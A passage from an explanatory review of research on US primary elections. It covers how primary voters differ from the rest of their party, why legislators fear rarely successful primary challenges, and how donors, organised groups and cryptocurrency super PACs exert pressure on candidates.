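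Newer evidence suggests some difference. *Do U.S. Elections Have a Primary Problem?* (Institute for Policy Research, 2025) describes Laurel Harbridge-Yong's 2024 survey of voters in California, Michigan and Nevada. Likely primary voters were more ideologically extreme than likely general election voters and had a larger gap between their feelings towards their own party and the other party, but they were no more supportive of undemocratic practices. These results compare primary voters with the general electorate, so they don't show how far primary voters differ from the rest of their own party.

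Together, the studies suggest a modest gap in views between each party's primary voters and the rest of the party, perhaps larger among Republicans. The gap is too small to explain why a candidate would abandon a position that most of the party supports.

### Open and closed primaries

Hill found little sign that closed primaries attract more extreme voters. More extreme voters would make primary voters' scores more spread out, but the standard deviation in 2010 was 1.08 in states with closed or semi-closed primaries and 1.07 elsewhere. In 2012 the figures were 1.15 and 1.17. After allowing for the views of each district's general electorate, voters in closed primaries were, if anything, slightly more centrist.

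California allows a comparison within one state because it had a semi-closed primary in 2010 and an all-party one in 2012. In both years, the spread of views among its primary voters was 1.05 times that in closed-primary states.

*Primaries and Candidates* (Nielson and Visalvanich, 2015) estimated the ideology of House candidates in 2008 and 2010 from their donors. In both parties, the most moderate candidates came from closed primaries.

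One explanation is that the rules affect who is allowed to vote much more than they affect who actually votes. People interested enough to vote in a primary may turn out under any system, and Nielson and Visalvanich point out that few voters cross over to another party's primary. They also cite the argument that party leaders have more control over closed primaries and use it to back candidates who can win the general election. Because Hill compares different states, it is also possible that states with closed primaries differ politically in ways that hide an effect of the rules.

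All-party primaries may work differently because they change both who can vote and which candidates voters can choose from. Harbridge-Yong's research on Alaska estimates that at least six moderates who won in 2022 would have lost under the old system. Democrats there could support a moderate Republican without giving up their say in other races.

The rules could also matter for an issue group with members in both parties, even if they do not change the average opinion of primary voters. All its members can choose the same party's ballot in an open primary, but in a closed one they have to vote in separate primaries unless some change their registration in time.

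### Same opinions, different priorities

Two groups of voters can hold the same opinions and still put very different pressure on a candidate. Suppose 10,000 Democrats vote only in November, another 10,000 also vote in the primary, and 60% of each group opposes a new pipeline. A poll on the pipeline would find no difference between the groups. But if 200 of the November-only voters and 1,000 of the primary voters would switch candidates over it, a candidate who supports the pipeline would risk five times as many votes among the primary voters.

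Burden and Kim tested whether primary voters give issues more weight than people who vote only in November. They used a national survey, the American National Election Studies, for six presidential elections between 1988 and 2020. For each group, they estimated how strongly party loyalty and four issues predicted the presidential vote.

Abortion and government spending mattered significantly more to primary voters than to people who voted only in November. Among November-only voters with the same party loyalty and the same views on the other issues, those with the most permissive view on abortion had about four times the odds of voting Democratic as those with the most restrictive view. Among comparable primary voters, they had nearly eight times the odds. The differences on health insurance and government aid to Black Americans were in the same direction but not significant.

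Estimates from separate models of this kind are hard to compare because they are all larger for a group whose votes are easier to predict. But party loyalty had about the same weight in both groups, so predictability alone probably does not explain the result.

Burden and Kim found no significant differences between primary voters and the rest of their party in 1988 and 1992, but three of the four differences from 2008 to 2020 were significant. The differences were larger among Republicans, and among Democrats none was significant for the presidential vote. In a second survey that checked turnout against official records, about half of the differences were significant.

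Burden and Kim looked at choices between a Democrat and a Republican, not between two candidates of the same party. The four issues they studied are also broad and familiar. A voter who gives more weight to abortion in a general election may not do the same for a new issue in a primary.

### The voters or the setting?

In a July 2021 experiment on the primary itself, Anderson and colleagues asked more than 13,000 people for their views on 12 issues, then described a fictional senator running for re-election. The senator's votes on three of those issues either all matched the respondent's views or all went against them.

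When the votes matched, the senator's margin over the challenger was 89 points better in a primary and 53 points better in a general election, a difference of 36 points. These effects are far bigger than any in a real campaign, where voters seldom learn three of a senator's votes at once, so the comparison between the two elections is more informative than either figure alone.

The researchers then looked at people who vote in both primaries and general elections, whom they had randomly assigned to be asked about one or the other. Agreement moved the margin by 90 points among those asked about a primary and 48 points among those asked about a general election. The same kind of voter therefore responded more strongly in a primary, probably because the candidates share a party label and voters have to judge them on something else.

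The experiment did not find that primary voters care more about issues in general. Among the senator's own partisans, agreement with the senator in a general election mattered more to people who vote only in November (71 points) than to people who also vote in primaries (47 points). That is hard to reconcile with Burden and Kim's results. One possible reason is that the experiment told everyone where the senator stood, whereas in real elections primary voters are more likely to know. Sides and colleagues found primary voters more interested in politics and better informed than others in the electorate.

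Choosing a candidate is harder in a real primary than it was in the experiment. *Tracing Polarization's Roots* uses a survey of 31,254 people in 27 congressional districts during the 2024 primary and general elections to argue that primary voters want candidates who share their policy views but struggle to elect them, because the candidates all have the same party label. A primary may therefore give voters more reason to choose on issues while making it harder for them to find out which candidates agree with them. An organised group can give them that information.

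Strong party feeling can also work against voting on issues. In Harbridge-Yong's surveys, people who most disliked the other party relative to their own were more likely to choose the candidate they thought could win instead of the one closer to their own views.

### What would settle the question

A direct test would ask members of one party whether a specific issue would make them reject a candidate they otherwise preferred, and use official records to separate primary voters from November-only voters. If 10% of primary voters and 5% of November-only voters would reject a candidate over the issue, a survey would need about 430 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the shares were 4% and 2%, it would need about 1,100 in each. Nielson and Visalvanich have called for surveys to ask more about how people behave in primaries.

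National surveys interview too few people to show whether primary voters in a single district think differently from the rest of their party. The 2010 data include about 25 primary voters per party in each district, so an issue that 4% of them vote on would come up in about one interview.

Researchers could instead start with people who have already acted on an issue, such as those who signed a petition or spoke at a public hearing, and look them up in the voter file. They could compare these people's primary turnout with that of neighbours of the same party and age who vote just as regularly in November. Records from before and after a campaign would also show whether it brought new voters into the primary or mainly reached people who already voted in primaries.

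## Why officeholders fear primary challenges that seldom succeed

Primary voters who care about an issue can change policy only if officeholders give way to them or lose to someone who will. Few lose; more than 98% of House members who seek renomination win it. There is no comparable record of how often officeholders give way, so the evidence has to come from what they say they fear and how they behave when a primary is near.

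### How a strong threat can produce few defeats

Suppose 20 members of Congress hold a position that gives each a one-in-four chance of losing a primary. If all 20 keep the position, about five will lose. If 16 change their position and two retire, only two are still at risk, and the most likely number of defeats is zero. A position that no primary voter cared about would also produce zero defeats. A low number of defeats therefore doesn't show whether nearly everyone is responding to the threat or nobody takes it seriously.

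Retirements complicate the count further. Seven Republican senators voted to convict Donald Trump in 2021, and only Bill Cassidy has since lost a primary. Four of the others retired instead of running again, according to OPB's *Louisiana senator who voted to convict Trump loses Republican primary* (2026). But some may have voted to convict because they were leaving. Richard Burr and Pat Toomey had said before the trial that they would not run again.

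Senator Thom Tillis of North Carolina is a clearer case. Jewish Insider's *The collapse of the political center* (2025) reports that he announced his retirement in 2025 after Trump threatened on social media to support a primary challenger. The threat may well have ended his Senate career, but his departure doesn't count as a primary defeat.

Most incumbents never face a serious primary challenge. Case (2025) notes in *How Extreme Primary Challengers Increase Polarization in Elections* that their opponents often have no political experience or raise no money.

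### State legislators and the gas tax

It is usually hard to tell whether a legislator who votes against a bill fears the voters or dislikes the bill. *Rejecting Compromise* (Anderson, Butler and Harbridge-Yong, 2020) avoids this problem by studying "half-loaf" compromises, which move policy towards what a legislator wants but not all the way. A legislator who cares only about the policy result should accept all of them.

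In June 2014, political scientists emailed state legislators across the country. They asked what gas tax each legislator would set, taking everything into account, and then described a bill that would only move the tax halfway from its current level to that figure. In Arkansas, where the tax was 22 cents a gallon, a legislator who wanted 40 cents would see a bill for 31 cents.

The Institute for Policy Research's *Why Do Legislators Reject 'Half-Loaf' Compromises?* reports that 23% of 257 legislators said they would vote against a compromise that gave them part of what they wanted. If 23% of the legislators who prefer a bill to current law always vote against it, about 65% of the chamber must prefer the bill for it to win a bare majority.

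The chapter *Legislators Reject Half-Loaf Compromises Because They Fear Voter Retribution* reports that legislators who thought voters were very likely to punish compromise were 21 percent less likely to vote for a compromise bill. Local officials showed a similar pattern.

*Legislative Holdouts* (2014), an early draft of the research by Anderson, Butler and Harbridge, compares fear of retribution with other motives. Legislators who expected heavy retribution were 22 percentage points more likely to reject the bill than those who expected none. Republicans were 23 points more likely to reject it than Democrats, and majority-party members were 18 points more likely than minority-party members. Legislators did not reject it more often when its sponsors came from the other party, so a wish to deny opponents credit does not seem to explain the refusals. Moral arguments for the bill made no difference.

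The survey has two weaknesses. Only about 5% of the legislators replied. The question about retribution also came after the vote on the bill, so some legislators who had just refused a reasonable offer may have blamed their voters to justify their refusal.

State legislators surveyed in person at conferences said they mostly feared primary voters, according to the chapter *Primary Voters as the Source of Punishment*, which also considers general election voters and donors. The legislators believed that primary voters wanted them to kill compromise bills and would punish them for voting yes.

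The same chapter examines congressional votes from 2011 to 2015. House Republicans were more likely to oppose compromise bills if their districts had more supporters of the Tea Party, a conservative movement that often threatened incumbents with primary challenges. This could be because they feared a challenge or because such districts tend to elect members who agree with the Tea Party.

### Whether voters punish compromise

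Anderson and colleagues then tested whether the legislators were right, using an experiment on a representative sample of the public. Most voters, including most primary voters, rewarded a legislator for compromising. But primary voters of the legislator's own party who opposed the particular compromise gave the legislator lower approval and were less willing to vote for him or her. About a third of a legislator's primary voters fell into this group. The group makes up about 15% of voters according to an interview for UC Santa Barbara's *A Recipe for Gridlock*, though that figure may be a share of the whole electorate.

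If a third of primary voters punish a compromise and the other two-thirds reward it, the legislator loses votes overall only if each punisher reacts more than twice as strongly as each rewarder. In the experiment, legislators usually gained more votes than they lost.

The chapter *Voter Punishment Is Rare but Real* gives several reasons for legislators to be cautious even though voters rarely punish them. A small group that objects to a legislator's vote can recruit or support a strong challenger, who can describe that vote as unfavorably as possible to people who had never heard of it. Members of the group may also choose a candidate based on that vote alone. And each compromise may anger different people. Five votes that each alienated a separate 5% of primary voters would together alienate a quarter of them.

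Primary results after gas tax votes suggest that the danger of losing a primary over a vote is usually small. Planetizen's *Wouldn't It be Nice if Legislators Were Rewarded* counts the legislators in eight states who voted to raise the tax. Of 293 Republicans, 287 won their next primary, as did 122 of 125 Democrats. Both rates are 98%, about the same as for House members in general. They could understate the danger, though, because legislators who expected trouble in a primary may have voted no.

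A tax can also be unpopular without endangering the politicians responsible. In May 2026, Oregon voters rejected a gas tax increase that the Democratic legislature had passed, but Governor Tina Kotek, a Democrat, easily won renomination the same day, according to Transport Topics' *Oregon Voters Reject Gas Tax Increase as Prices Soar*. Republicans, who had led the campaign against the tax, cannot vote in Oregon's Democratic primary.

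### Caught between two electorates

In their 2023 working paper, Anderson and colleagues ask what a senator gains or loses by siding with primary voters when a majority of the general electorate disagrees. For each election, they calculate:

```
change in the senator's margin =
    effect of agreeing with voters × (share in favour − share against)
```

The effects, 89 points in a primary and 53 in a general election, come from their experiment with a fictional senator. Suppose 65% of primary voters favour a bill but only 45% of general election voters do, and the rest oppose it. Voting for the bill would improve the senator's margin by about 27 points in the primary (0.89 × 30) and reduce it by about 5 points in the general election (0.53 × 10).

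The researchers repeated this for every senator and 21 issues, and found that siding with primary voters was the better choice in 84% of the cases where the two majorities disagreed. Because the experiment exaggerates both effects, they also tried other values.

| Assumed effect in the primary | Assumed effect in the general election | Cases that favour siding with primary voters |
|---|---|---|
| 89 points | 53 points | 84% |
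| 25 points | 25 points | 73% |
| 25 points | 35 points | 64% |
| 53 points | 89 points | 56% |

Primary voters have more influence even in the last row because they are usually more united. A 65% to 35% majority can reward or punish a senator more than a 55% to 45% majority can.

This calculation is about votes, but a senator cares about winning. A senator who expects to win the primary by 50 points can lose 27 and still win, while losing five would defeat one who expects to win in November by three. Anderson and colleagues recognise that closeness matters but leave it out of the calculation. Including it could reverse the result for a senator from a swing state.

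Across eight issues on which the Senate voted, the researchers found 235 cases in which most of a senator's primary voters disagreed with most of the general electorate. Senators sided with the primary voters in 66% of them. In these cases, a 10-point rise in primary voters' support for a bill was associated with a 4-point rise in the chance that the senator voted for it, while support in the general electorate had no clear relationship with the vote. Some of these senators probably already agreed with their primary voters, so 66% is an upper limit on how often fear of a primary challenge decided the vote.

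### The cost of an extreme nominee

A party can do worse in a general election because of the candidate its primary voters chose. In *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?* (2015), Andrew Hall studied US House primaries from 1980 to 2010 in which a more extreme candidate faced a more moderate one. He judged candidates' ideology by who donated to them, and compared races the extremist narrowly won with those the extremist narrowly lost. Chance largely decides such close contests, so the two groups of districts should otherwise be similar.

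Nominating the extremist reduced the party's share of the general election vote by about 9 to 13 percentage points and its chance of winning the seat by 35 to 54 points. The other party won the seat so often that, on average, nominating an extremist moved the district's representation in the opposite direction.

The effect on who holds office depends on the district. A party that could expect 55% of the vote would fall to between 42% and 46% and lose, while one that could expect 70% would still win comfortably. The vote loss Hall found is therefore a much stronger check on primary voters in competitive districts than in safe ones.

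The best-known examples are Senate races. In Delaware in 2010, Republican primary voters chose Christine O'Donnell over Mike Castle, a former governor. Brookings' *How factional primaries could turn a Democratic wave into a trickle* lists her nomination among those that kept Republicans from winning the Senate that year. Two years later, Richard Mourdock beat Senator Richard Lugar in Indiana's Republican primary, and the Democrat Joe Donnelly won the seat, according to Semafor.

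This penalty may have shrunk since Hall's data ended. Fowler and Fu (2026), in *Do Primary Elections Exacerbate Congressional Polarization?*, cite newer research suggesting that moderate candidates now have less of an advantage. Hall also measured candidates' overall ideology. A nominee who is moderate on most issues but takes an unpopular position on one may face a much smaller penalty, or none if few general election voters care about that issue.

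Incumbents may also find little reassurance in the fact that a challenger who beats them could lose the general election. Mourdock lost in November after defeating Lugar in the primary, but Lugar was still out of office. Primary voters could prevent such losses by choosing the candidate more likely to win the general election, but Anderson and colleagues review studies in which only 10% to 18% of voters did this.

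### Senators before an election

Senators used to become more moderate as an election approached. Economists who studied votes on guns and the environment up to 2012 found that senators in both parties moved towards the other party's positions. Mike Cowburn and Sean Theriault have since found that Republican senators stopped moderating after the rise of the Tea Party, and may now vote more conservatively to discourage challengers from the right.

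In *When Republicans stopped moderating to win*, on the blog smotus, the political scientist Seth Masket describes earlier research and adds a test covering votes since the 1940s. He compared senators facing re-election with those who were not, allowing for how each state had voted for president. Democrats still move to the right before an election. Republicans used to move to the left, but now appear to move to the right as well.

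The shifts are only 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. They began at least a few years before Trump's rise, so his personal influence cannot fully explain them. A Republican who moves right could be responding to a real threat or overestimating it. Masket points out that several Republicans seem to have lost in 2022 because they came across as too extreme.

### Two very different estimates

Ideological challenges come in waves. The Scholars Strategy Network describes one among Republicans in 1994, another with the Tea Party from 2010 and a third among Democrats in 2018 and 2020. *The primary threat* (Barton, 2022) examines whether the possibility of such a challenge changes which bills members co-sponsor, or formally add their names to in support, even if they never face one.

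Members of Congress who had faced a challenger from their party's ideological extreme were less likely to co-sponsor bills with someone from the other party. Barton attributes about a quarter of the increase in congressional polarisation over four decades to the growing threat of these challenges, according to Good Authority's *Congress is polarized. Fear of being 'primaried' is one reason*.

Fowler and Fu reached a far smaller figure by looking at members' votes on bills. Because primary dates differ by state, some members have already won their nominations while others are still campaigning. Using about 8 million votes from 1995 to 2022, Fowler and Fu compared each member's voting before and after the primary with that of members of the same party who voted on the same bills but had primaries on other dates.

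After their primaries, House members were 0.23 percentage points less likely to cast an ideologically extreme vote, and senators were 0.69 points less likely. If all members always voted as they do just after winning a primary, the gap between the parties in the House would shrink by about 1%. The effect was larger for House members with a primary challenger (0.39 points) and for those whose strongest challenger was well funded and more extreme than they were (0.91 points). It was too small to detect among members without a challenger.

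One direct test of deterrence compared House members' votes before and after their state's deadline for entering a primary. Members who wanted to scare off challengers would have the most reason to vote in a more extreme way before the deadline. Instead, members became slightly more extreme after it, which suggests that they were reacting to the campaign rather than trying to prevent one.

The two estimates differ partly because Barton's covers a change over decades, while Fowler and Fu's covers only what happens around a single date. A member who wins a primary in June will face another in two years and may not want to look inconsistent, so much of the fear would remain after the primary. Fowler and Fu accept that their method may understate the effect for these reasons. They reply that voters remember recent votes best, and that the effect is only slightly larger among members who are unlikely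 to run again.

Many things changed in Congress over those four decades, so it is difficult to isolate how much primary threats contributed to Barton's larger figure. Co-sponsoring a bill is also easier to give up than a vote on its final passage, because co-sponsorship seldom decides whether the bill becomes law.

Neither study isolates a single issue. If primary voters moved members' votes by 10 points on 2% of bills and not at all on the rest, the average change would be 0.2 points, almost exactly what Fowler and Fu found in the House. Their results by subject do not show such a concentration. They found no clear effect on bills about social welfare, agriculture or civil liberties, although categories this broad could hide a response on one narrow issue.

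A few members have changed course after a defeat. Cassidy sided with Democrats for the first time on a war powers resolution after losing the Louisiana primary, according to Brookings' *So far, Trump's political revenge campaigns have been successful*. Fear of primary voters may have held him back until then, but resentment of Trump could explain the change equally well.

### Misjudgement

Officeholders may be wrong about the danger. The R Street Institute's *Anticipating Trouble* concludes that members of Congress adjust in advance to fend off challengers and often overstate the threat.

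Officeholders can also be wrong about what voters want. For *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron asked 3,765 state legislators and candidates to estimate support for policies in their districts, then compared the answers with estimates of actual opinion. Politicians in both parties thought their constituents were much more conservative than those constituents really were, and Republicans made larger errors. Broockman and Skovron suggest this is because Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators.

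The same mechanism could help any motivated minority. A legislator who receives 200 letters against a bill and five in favour learns that its opponents care more, but may also wrongly conclude that they outnumber its supporters. Hill's theory does not cover this mistake, which could give a group more influence than its size and intensity justify.

Some of what looks like misjudgement may be reasonable caution. A member with a 2% chance of losing each primary would have about an 18% chance of losing at least one of ten. A defeat usually ends a congressional career, while giving way on an issue that most voters ignore may do the member almost no harm, so even a member who judges the odds accurately might give way. Surprise defeats can also make the odds seem worse than they are, according to a passage quoted in Unite America's report on primaries.

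The gas tax research suggests that legislators correctly expect some primary voters, usually in their own party, to punish them for compromising. But they overestimate how many will, since most primary voters reward compromise.

### Conviction

Other officeholders may hold the position regardless of any primary threat. In the gas tax survey, Anderson and colleagues asked legislators what tax they, their voters and their party leaders each wanted, and compared the answers with the tax each legislator would set in office. Legislators' own views had about 58% of the weight, voters' 28% and party leaders' 14%. A politician who sides with a motivated minority may therefore do so mainly because they agree with it.

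Voters may have more influence than these weights suggest, because they help decide which convictions legislators bring to office. If a party's primary voters reject every candidate who supports gun control, its legislators can all sincerely oppose gun control without ever feeling threatened. The weights also depend on legislators' reports of what their voters want, and legislators may assume that voters agree with them.

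It is hard to tell whether members hold a position on an old issue out of conviction or fear of a primary challenge, because primary voters may have been choosing candidates by that position for decades. A new issue is a better test because most sitting members won their first nomination before it arose, so voters could not have selected them for their position on it. If such a member takes a clear position and then reverses it as a primary approaches, fear becomes a more plausible explanation, especially if retiring members do not reverse theirs.

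## Pressure from voters compared with pressure from organised groups and donors

A legislator who changes position before a primary may fear the voters, or may fear a union, campaign group or industry that could find and fund an opponent. The six-premise argument is about voters, but some political scientists think organised groups matter more. If they are right, a position can hurt a legislator within a party even when hardly any of its voters care about it.

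### Parties as coalitions of groups

Kathleen Bawn and five other political scientists argued in *A Theory of Political Parties* (2012) that a party is a coalition of interest groups and activists who want particular policies from government. They rejected the median voter model's view of a party as a team of politicians who want to win elections. In their theory, the groups agree on a shared list of demands, look for candidates who will be loyal to it, and help those candidates win nominations. McCarty and Schickler's (2018) review describes successful politicians in this theory as mainly "reliable agents" of the groups.

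The theory relies on voters not paying close attention. Bawn and colleagues use the term "electoral blind spot" for the range of policies where voters cannot tell whether a party is serving them or its groups. A change to bank accounting rules probably falls inside it, but a large income tax rise does not. Groups ask for as much as the blind spot allows, and accept a more moderate nominee only when they need one to win in November. The blind spot is larger in a primary, where few people follow the race and every candidate has the same party label.

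A small group can also gain influence by joining a coalition. Suppose five groups each sway a different 4% of the voters in a primary. A candidate could offend any one of them and still win. If the five agree to oppose anyone who rejects a core demand of any member, offending one puts 20% of the vote at risk.

In an older view, which Protect Democracy's *How Did We Get Here* traces to Anthony Downs, ambitious politicians run the party and make promises to various groups in order to win elections. They must consider what the groups want, but the groups may not make the decisions. If breaking with a group would win more votes than it lost, a party run by politicians would do so, while a party run by groups would not.

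Presidential nominations are a weak point for the group theory. Donald Trump won the Republican nomination in 2016 although most of the party's leaders preferred someone else. Voters hear about presidential candidates for months, so they need groups to tell them who stands for what much less than they do in a House primary.

### What groups do that scattered voters cannot

Voters can only choose among the candidates on the ballot, but organised groups can recruit new ones, as local parties routinely do. *Why Local Party Leaders Don't Support Nominating Centrists* (Broockman, Carnes and colleagues, 2021) reports that 46% of 1,118 county party chairs said they played a very important role in recruiting or supporting primary candidates for the state legislature or the US House. In another survey, more than 57% of state legislative candidates said their local party had been important in encouraging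 them to run. An issue group can recruit candidates in the same way to advance a single demand.

Burden and Kim review earlier research which found that congressional candidates more moderate than their primary voters drew more opponents and won smaller shares of the primary vote. Those opponents may have decided to run on their own or at a group's urging, so the finding is consistent with pressure from either voters or organised groups.

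Groups also help voters learn where candidates stand, which is the third premise. A scorecard lists a legislator's votes on the group's issue, marks each one right or wrong, and adds them up, so supporters need only remember the total. Canvassers can then show the scorecard to people who already agree with the group. In the earlier example of a 60,000-vote primary, 6,000 people would decide on one issue and would otherwise split evenly. If only 30% of them know the candidates' positions, the margin changes by 3 points. If canvassing raises that share to 80%, the margin changes by 8 points, without anyone changing their opinion.

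A group with money but few such supporters has a harder job. To move the margin by the same 8 points, it must persuade 2,400 people, or 4% of the primary's voters, to switch candidates. Those people do not care about its issue, so its advertisements have to give them another reason to switch.

### Whether nominees follow donors or voters

*Donors, Primary Elections, and Polarization in the United States* (Kujala, 2020) compared about 3,600 winners of House primaries from 2002 to 2010 with the donors, party supporters and general electorate in their districts. Kujala scored nominees and donors using donation records, so that people who gave to conservatives counted as conservative, as did candidates who received money from them. The donors were everyone in the district who had given to a presidential candidate, on average more than 2,300 Democrats and 1,000 Republicans per district. Voters'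 views came from surveys of 120,000 people, and experts' ratings of nominees helped place all the groups on one scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

The table gives the results that Kujala described for Good Authority, a political science site. Each figure is how many points more extreme a nominee was when the group in the column heading was one point more extreme.

| Nominee | Partisan donors (nominees of both parties) | Democrats in the district (Democratic nominees only) |
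|---|---|---|
| Incumbent | 1.12 | 0.68 |
| Challenger | 1.29 | 0.54 |
| Candidate for an open seat | 1.56 | 0.97 |

Republican nominees' positions followed those of donors and had no clear relationship to those of the party's supporters or the district. Democratic incumbents had weaker ties to donors in competitive districts than in safe ones, but competition made no difference among Republicans.

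The study probably overstates the donors' influence. The scores for nominees and donors come from the same kind of record, which may explain part of the match between them. A nominee who copied the donors would move one point for each point they moved, yet every figure in the donors' column is above one. The voters' averages come from only about 100 supporters of each party per district, and this imprecision makes voters' influence look weaker than it is. Many of those supporters would not have voted in a primary. The data also stop in 2010, the year super PACs appeared. These committees may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate spending with them.

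Donors differ from their party's voters on particular issues, and not only by holding more extreme versions of the same views. The Niskanen Center's *How Donor Opinion Distorts American Parties* describes Neil Malhotra's finding that Republican donors are more conservative than other Republicans on economic issues, while Democratic donors are more liberal than other Democrats on social issues. Donors in both parties favour globalisation more than their party's voters do, so a candidate of either party who follows the donors on trade moves away from the party's voters.

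Individual donors give more in the most competitive districts and against the opponents they disagree with most, according to an LSE (2024) blog post. A candidate's position on one issue may therefore lose votes and also bring in donations for the other side.

### Party officials as a brake

Party officials have a reason to resist groups that want an extreme nominee, because such a nominee can lose a winnable seat. In 2013 the director of the Republicans' Senate campaign committee said that getting a nominee who could win in November was "the only thing we care about". Hassell (2018) quotes the remark in *Principled Moderation* and tests whether party leaders behave that way.

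Hassell studied contested Senate primaries between 2012 and 2014. Party committees steer wealthy donors towards the candidates they like, so Hassell used donors shared with the committees to identify the party's favourite in each race. These favourites were more moderate than their rivals. The difference appeared in safe and unwinnable states rather than in competitive ones, where it should have been clearest if party leaders were only trying to win. Hassell concluded that the leaders backed moderates because they were moderates themselves. In *Will Strengthening Party Fundraising Result in More Moderate Politics?* (2018), Hassell warns that the leadership's preferences would change if other people took over. The test covers only two election years, and donors who like moderates may have found them without the party's help.

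County party chairs preferred extreme candidates to centrists. In November 2013 Broockman and colleagues showed each chair two invented candidates for an open seat, with randomly chosen jobs, talents and political views, and asked which one the chair would encourage to run. Candidates with the views of a typical party voter did best. But when one candidate was more centrist than that voter and the other more extreme, 63% of Democratic chairs and 91% of Republican chairs chose the extreme one. The preference was just as strong in counties where the two parties were evenly matched.

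Three-quarters of the Republican chairs thought the more extreme candidate was also more likely to win the general election. Democratic chairs saw no clear difference. Chairs in both parties, like the state legislators in Broockman and Skovron's survey, thought their areas were more conservative than they really were. Broockman and colleagues suggest that activists work hard to give local officials this impression, and that the officials seldom have detailed polls to check it against.

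Only 18% of the chairs replied, though those who did resembled the full list in party, region and county size. The survey also dates from the height of the Tea Party. Its questions were about general ideology, so it cannot show whether a chair would reject a candidate over one issue. It does suggest an easier route for a motivated minority than persuading national leaders, because committees of local activists usually choose the county chair, and members of an issue group can join those committees.

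### Cryptocurrency in 2024

The cryptocurrency industry is a nearly pure example of pressure from donors, because it had a lot of money to spend but few voters cared about cryptocurrency. Its super PACs spent $130 million on the 2024 elections, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). The largest, Fairshake, has one affiliate for Republicans, Defend American Jobs, and one for Democrats, Protect Progress. Ripple, Coinbase, Jump Crypto and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz gave about $155 million of the $160 million that Fairshake had raised by June 2024, according to NBC Miami. The journalist Charles Duhigg, quoted in Axios' *Silicon Valley's political muscles* (2024), estimated that the industry supplied almost half of all corporate donations to political committees in that election cycle.

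In a Federal Reserve survey released in May 2024, about 7% of American adults, or 18 million people, had owned or used cryptocurrency in the past year, down from 12% in 2021. In a primary with 60,000 voters, 7% would be 4,200 people, though the actual number would probably be lower because owners tend to be young and primary voters are older than the general electorate. Not all owners would vote on the issue. If one in ten of the 4,200 backed the same candidate because of it, and they would otherwise have split evenly, the margin would change by 0.7 points. Stand With Crypto, a nonprofit that tries to turn owners into a voting bloc, had collected 1.1 million email addresses, equal to about 0.4% of American adults.

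Fairshake's first big target was Katie Porter, a Democratic member of the House who ran for California's open Senate seat in March 2024. According to FactCheck.org's profile *Fairshake*, the group spent more than $10 million against her and reportedly feared she would become another ally for Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of the cryptocurrency industry. Porter had criticised cryptocurrency mining's energy use but was otherwise not an outspoken opponent, according to CoinDesk's *Crypto Political Group Fairshake Targets California Senate Candidate Katie Porter* (2024).

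The first advertisement accused Porter of taking campaign money from big banks, drug companies and oil companies. Others called her a fake, an actor and a hypocrite, The Columbian reported. Fairshake ran separate online advertisements urging cryptocurrency owners to vote against Porter, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), which noted that cryptocurrency had not been a major issue in the primary. Fairshake said California had 8 million cryptocurrency owners, but at the national rate in the Federal Reserve's survey it would have about 2 million.

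A poll in the weeks before the primary put Porter and the Republican Steve Garvey narrowly behind Adam Schiff, another Democrat. Porter finished a distant third, and only the top two advanced. Fairshake claimed that the alliance with Warren had "ended her career in Congress". Fairshake's advertisements may well have hurt Porter, but Schiff's campaign was also running advertisements that raised Garvey's profile among Republicans. If enough Republicans united behind Garvey, Porter would have missed the top two anyway.

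Credit is even harder to assign in two House primaries that year. Jamaal Bowman of New York lost by about 58% to 42% after Fairshake spent $2 million against him. The super PAC of the American Israel Public Affairs Committee (AIPAC), a pro-Israel lobby, spent $14.5 million in the same race, Common Dreams reported. Fairshake's advertisements did not mention cryptocurrency and repeated AIPAC's accusation of antisemitism, according to White, in *Activity tagged "AIPAC"*. Fairshake also claimed a win when Cori Bush of Missouri lost, CoinDesk (2024) reported. But ABC News' *Pro-Israel groups spent big to oust two Squad members in primaries* (2024) found that groups concerned with Israel and Gaza had heavily shaped both contests.

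Spending on open seats drew less attention. Protect Progress spent nearly $1 million supporting Julie Johnson in Texas and also backed Shomari Figures in Alabama. According to Blockworks, voters could learn little about Figures's views on digital assets beyond a line on his campaign website about the "evolving digital asset landscape".

By late June 2024 Fairshake had backed the winner in 33 of the 35 congressional primaries it had entered. Half a dozen of those wins came on one night, in uncompetitive races. A group that backed only favourites would have much the same record, so this record is weak evidence of Fairshake's power over voters.

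### How politicians responded

Politicians still responded, before Fairshake had spent anything on the general election. Senator Jon Tester of Montana, a Democrat, said in 2022 that cryptocurrency did not "pass the smell test". In June 2024, during a difficult re-election campaign, he said he was keeping an open mind about several bills. He and two other Democrats in hard races, Bob Casey of Pennsylvania and Jacky Rosen of Nevada, were among the 11 Senate Democrats who had voted to overturn guidance on cryptocurrency from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets.

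Eight other Democrats voted the same way, so difficult campaigns cannot be the only reason. Some senators may have come to think the guidance was bad policy. But the threat, which concerned the November election rather than a primary, is a plausible part of the explanation for Tester, whose tone changed within two years on a subject that few Montana voters raised.

Bouton and colleagues' model leaves out money. Cryptocurrency needs an extra term, M, for the electoral value of a group's spending, or of its decision not to spend against the politician:

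```
electoral gain from giving way = χ·Δ + M
```

Suppose 0.5% of voters care about cryptocurrency with an intensity of 5, nobody on the other side cares, and 80% of those who care know how the politician voted. Then χ·Δ is 0.02, well below the personal cost of 0.06 in the earlier example. If M is 0.05, the total is 0.07 and the politician gives way. M does not depend on χ, since the advertisements need not mention the vote that provoked them. A rich group's pressure can therefore work even if the third and fourth premises, that voters know the candidates' positions and vote on them, are false. The personal cost is also likely to be small when the subject is technical and most politicians have no firm convictions about it.

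### A weaker record in 2026

The industry spent more in 2026, and the limits of its method became clearer. In Illinois, Fairshake spent more than $10 million against Juliana Stratton in the Democratic Senate primary, about as much as it had spent against Porter, and Stratton won. Matt Brown (2026), in *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois's Democratic primaries*, reported that the crypto and AI groups' advertisements only occasionally alluded to their industries and mostly promised to fight Trump. La Shawn Ford won a House nomination in the state despite nearly $2.5 million in opposition spending by Fairshake. Another progressive, Robert Peters, lost after Fairshake spent over $800,000 against him.

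Protect Progress did better in Texas's 18th district, where it spent nearly $5 million to help Christian Menefee beat Al Green, according to Axios' *How AI, crypto and AIPAC are ending political careers* (2026). Both were incumbents, so at least one had to lose.

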